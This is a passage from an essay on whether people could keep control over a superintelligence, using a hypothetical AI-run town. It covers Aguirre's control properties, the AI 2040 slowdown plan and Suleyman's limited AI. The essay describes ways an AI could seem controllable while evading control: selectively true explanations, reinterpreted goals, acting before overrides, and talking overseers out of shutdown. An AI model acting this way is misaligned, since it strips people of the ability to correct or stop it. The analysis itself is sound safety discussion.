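This is good evidence that some people give up personal judgement voluntarily and are pleased with the result. It is much weaker evidence about life under a superintelligence, because Claude doesn't control its users' news or water, and they can check its answers with a friend or another chatbot. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over years.

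Their definition of disempowerment also leaves out the main feature of a managed environment. They count people as empowered within their situation if they see it accurately, judge it by their own values and act on those values. By that standard, even a prisoner can be empowered, and a chemist who understood exactly what the AI had forbidden and did honest work within the limits would count as fully empowered.

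The researchers also don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone with a satellite navigation device loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars, as long as nobody hostile can switch off the satellites. Residents who had forgotten how to run their waterworks would have water as long as the AI chose to run them, but they couldn't take over if they wanted it to stop.

### What it would take to overrule the AI

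Residents who worked out their situation would still have to take control back. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control of an AI by five properties. The table applies them to the managed town.

| Property | What the residents would need | How they could seem to have it but lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensibility | To understand what the AI does with the river, and why | Its explanations are true but omit what matters |
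| Goal modification | To make it put farms before data centres | It accepts the new goal but interprets it to suit the old one |
| Behavioural boundaries | To keep it out of elections | It never touches the ballots but still chooses the news |
| Decision override | To reverse a decision to flood a field | The field is under water before the council meets |
| Emergency shutdown | To turn it off | Nobody else can run the waterworks |

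Aguirre argues that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence, even if it were perfectly aligned. One reason is speed. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes Aguirre's analogy of a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. If she takes a week to decide something, the company waits nearly a year. Even entirely loyal staff will find ways around her, because the business can't function otherwise. Aguirre also imagines an AI created by a potted fern, which has left some notes and can answer one question a week. However devoted the AI is, it has to make most decisions itself.

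Speed alone doesn't determine who has control, because fast organisations often have to wait for slow ones. Drug companies wait years for a regulator's approval because they can't legally sell the drug without it. The chief executive, by contrast, loses control because her staff can act without her signature. If a floodgate opened only when two councillors turned their keys, the AI would have to wait for them, however long they took.

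A superintelligence might still be able to persuade the people holding the keys to turn them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a kind of control in which an AI follows an overseer's instructions, including an instruction to shut down, and does not inappropriately influence the overseer. The second condition is essential because an AI that can out-argue champion debaters could leave the off switch connected and talk everyone out of using it.

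The councillors might also not know which decisions to refuse. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants by doing what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. In one version, people fail to stop a disease that they could have stopped if they had first learned more about the world, which an ant could not have told them to do. Residents might similarly have a working override but be unable to tell which of the AI's thousand decisions that day would lose them the valley in ten years.

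All five properties would also have to hold when the AI preferred otherwise. If it shut down on request only because it liked to please people, the residents would merely have its permission to turn it off.

### Signs of a domain outside the AI's control

Residents who can't inspect the AI could look for information that it can't alter, such as a painted river gauge that anyone can read, or reporters who travel on foot and print their own newspaper. Such information would be one sign of a domain outside the AI's control. Even one source is useful, because an AI that falsified all other measurements of the river would have to keep them consistent with the gauge, or someone might notice.

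Another sign would be that people could move to somewhere to live that the same AI does not manage. In Tegmark's scenario, moving from the art sector to the party sector would not count, because the same AI runs both. People's approval would also be more informative if they could leave, because those who stayed would have turned down an alternative.

Residents should also be able to change the rules, including rules the AI would rather keep. A vote on something the AI doesn't care about, such as the library, doesn't show that they can. A better test would be whether the council could halve the data centres' water supply, and whether the new limit was still in force a year later.

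The last sign is that people have physical supplies that don't come from the AI, such as food, seed, tools, fuel and medicine. The other signs depend on this one. People who leave still have to eat, and a council that relies on the AI for drinking water can't use its shutdown switch without losing that water. Butler's novel *Erewhon* describes the same problem with steam.

A town could test its independence by doing without the AI for one week a year, as hospitals test their backup generators. This would show whether people still had the skills and supplies they needed, and the practice would help preserve both. The test would not show whether the AI would accept a permanent shutdown, because the AI would have little reason to resist a harmless drill.

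These safeguards would be much easier to keep than to regain. An AI able to manage the town could probably also stop the residents from building their own waterworks, and after a few generations they might have forgotten how to build one. This is a strong reason to decide before anyone builds a superintelligence how much control to give up.

### Proposals for staying out

The simplest proposal is not to build a superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for preventing the development of superintelligence, and of the human-level general AI that would come before it, and for building other kinds of AI instead. If this worked, it would remove the argument's first premise, and nobody would have to find out whether people could overrule a superintelligence.

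The main objection is that a ban might not last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Governments might hide chips. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a small laboratory could train a dangerous AI on equipment no inspector could find. Meanwhile, people might die in wars or pandemics that AI could have prevented.

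Some people therefore want to go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. This might make a ban last longer, but it would also make a hidden stock of chips more valuable to whoever had one. The objection doesn't show that a ban would be worse than a race, since even a ban that collapsed after 20 years would give people 20 years to prepare.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, recommends delaying superintelligence. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could postpone it from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown". Each would inspect the other's data centres. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment inside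 guarded buildings.

The plan tries to keep these steps reversible. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that if the agreement broke down after several years, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, so they would race even faster. To prevent this, each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. They could also put the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either government could then destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone or starting a world war.

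But the reversibility applies to computing power and the balance between governments, and it is meant to be temporary. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, people would hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to AIs once they were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. An American president would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them. The AIs would "continue to let humans run the policy layer of government", so humans would run it with the AIs' permission.

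Under the plan, people spend years making sure that the AIs are trustworthy and then give up the power to overrule them. For anyone who wants people to keep a guaranteed domain, this is the most serious objection to the plan. A defender can answer that people would make this choice with far more knowledge than a race would allow, and that leaving nuclear missiles under human control is dangerous too.

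Governments may also never adopt the plan. The group that proposed it gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that they will adopt something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if they do. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17 percent that governments adopt it and avoid total catastrophe. The group's forecast timelines have also shortened since July, which leaves governments less time to agree. Kokotajlo still considers it the least bad plan he knows of.

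Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposes building only limited systems. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes AI that works on particular problems with restricted autonomy. His example is medical diagnosis, where Microsoft's system solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases and doctors solved at most about 20 percent. In a separate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that such AI must remain subordinate to humanity forever.

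An AI that could only diagnose diseases could not manage a town, and it would not be a superintelligence in the sense used here. Suleyman's proposal is therefore closer to Aguirre's than its name suggests. But Aguirre wants everyone to stop, while Suleyman mainly describes what one company intends to build.

Competition is the main difficulty. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability. A rival that does the opposite may end up with the more powerful AI. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems might develop faster, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how developers can guarantee safety. He calls for companies and governments to coordinate, but Microsoft can't make the others comply.

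It may also be hard to keep each system within its domain. Suleyman's first example of a use for his AI is a companion for everyone who wants one, to help them learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion would be involved in much of a person's life, including the relationships in which Claude's users were most likely to hand over their judgement. Even systems that stayed narrow could together leave people as powerless as the residents of the town with no manager, where separate AIs control the river, the prices and the news.
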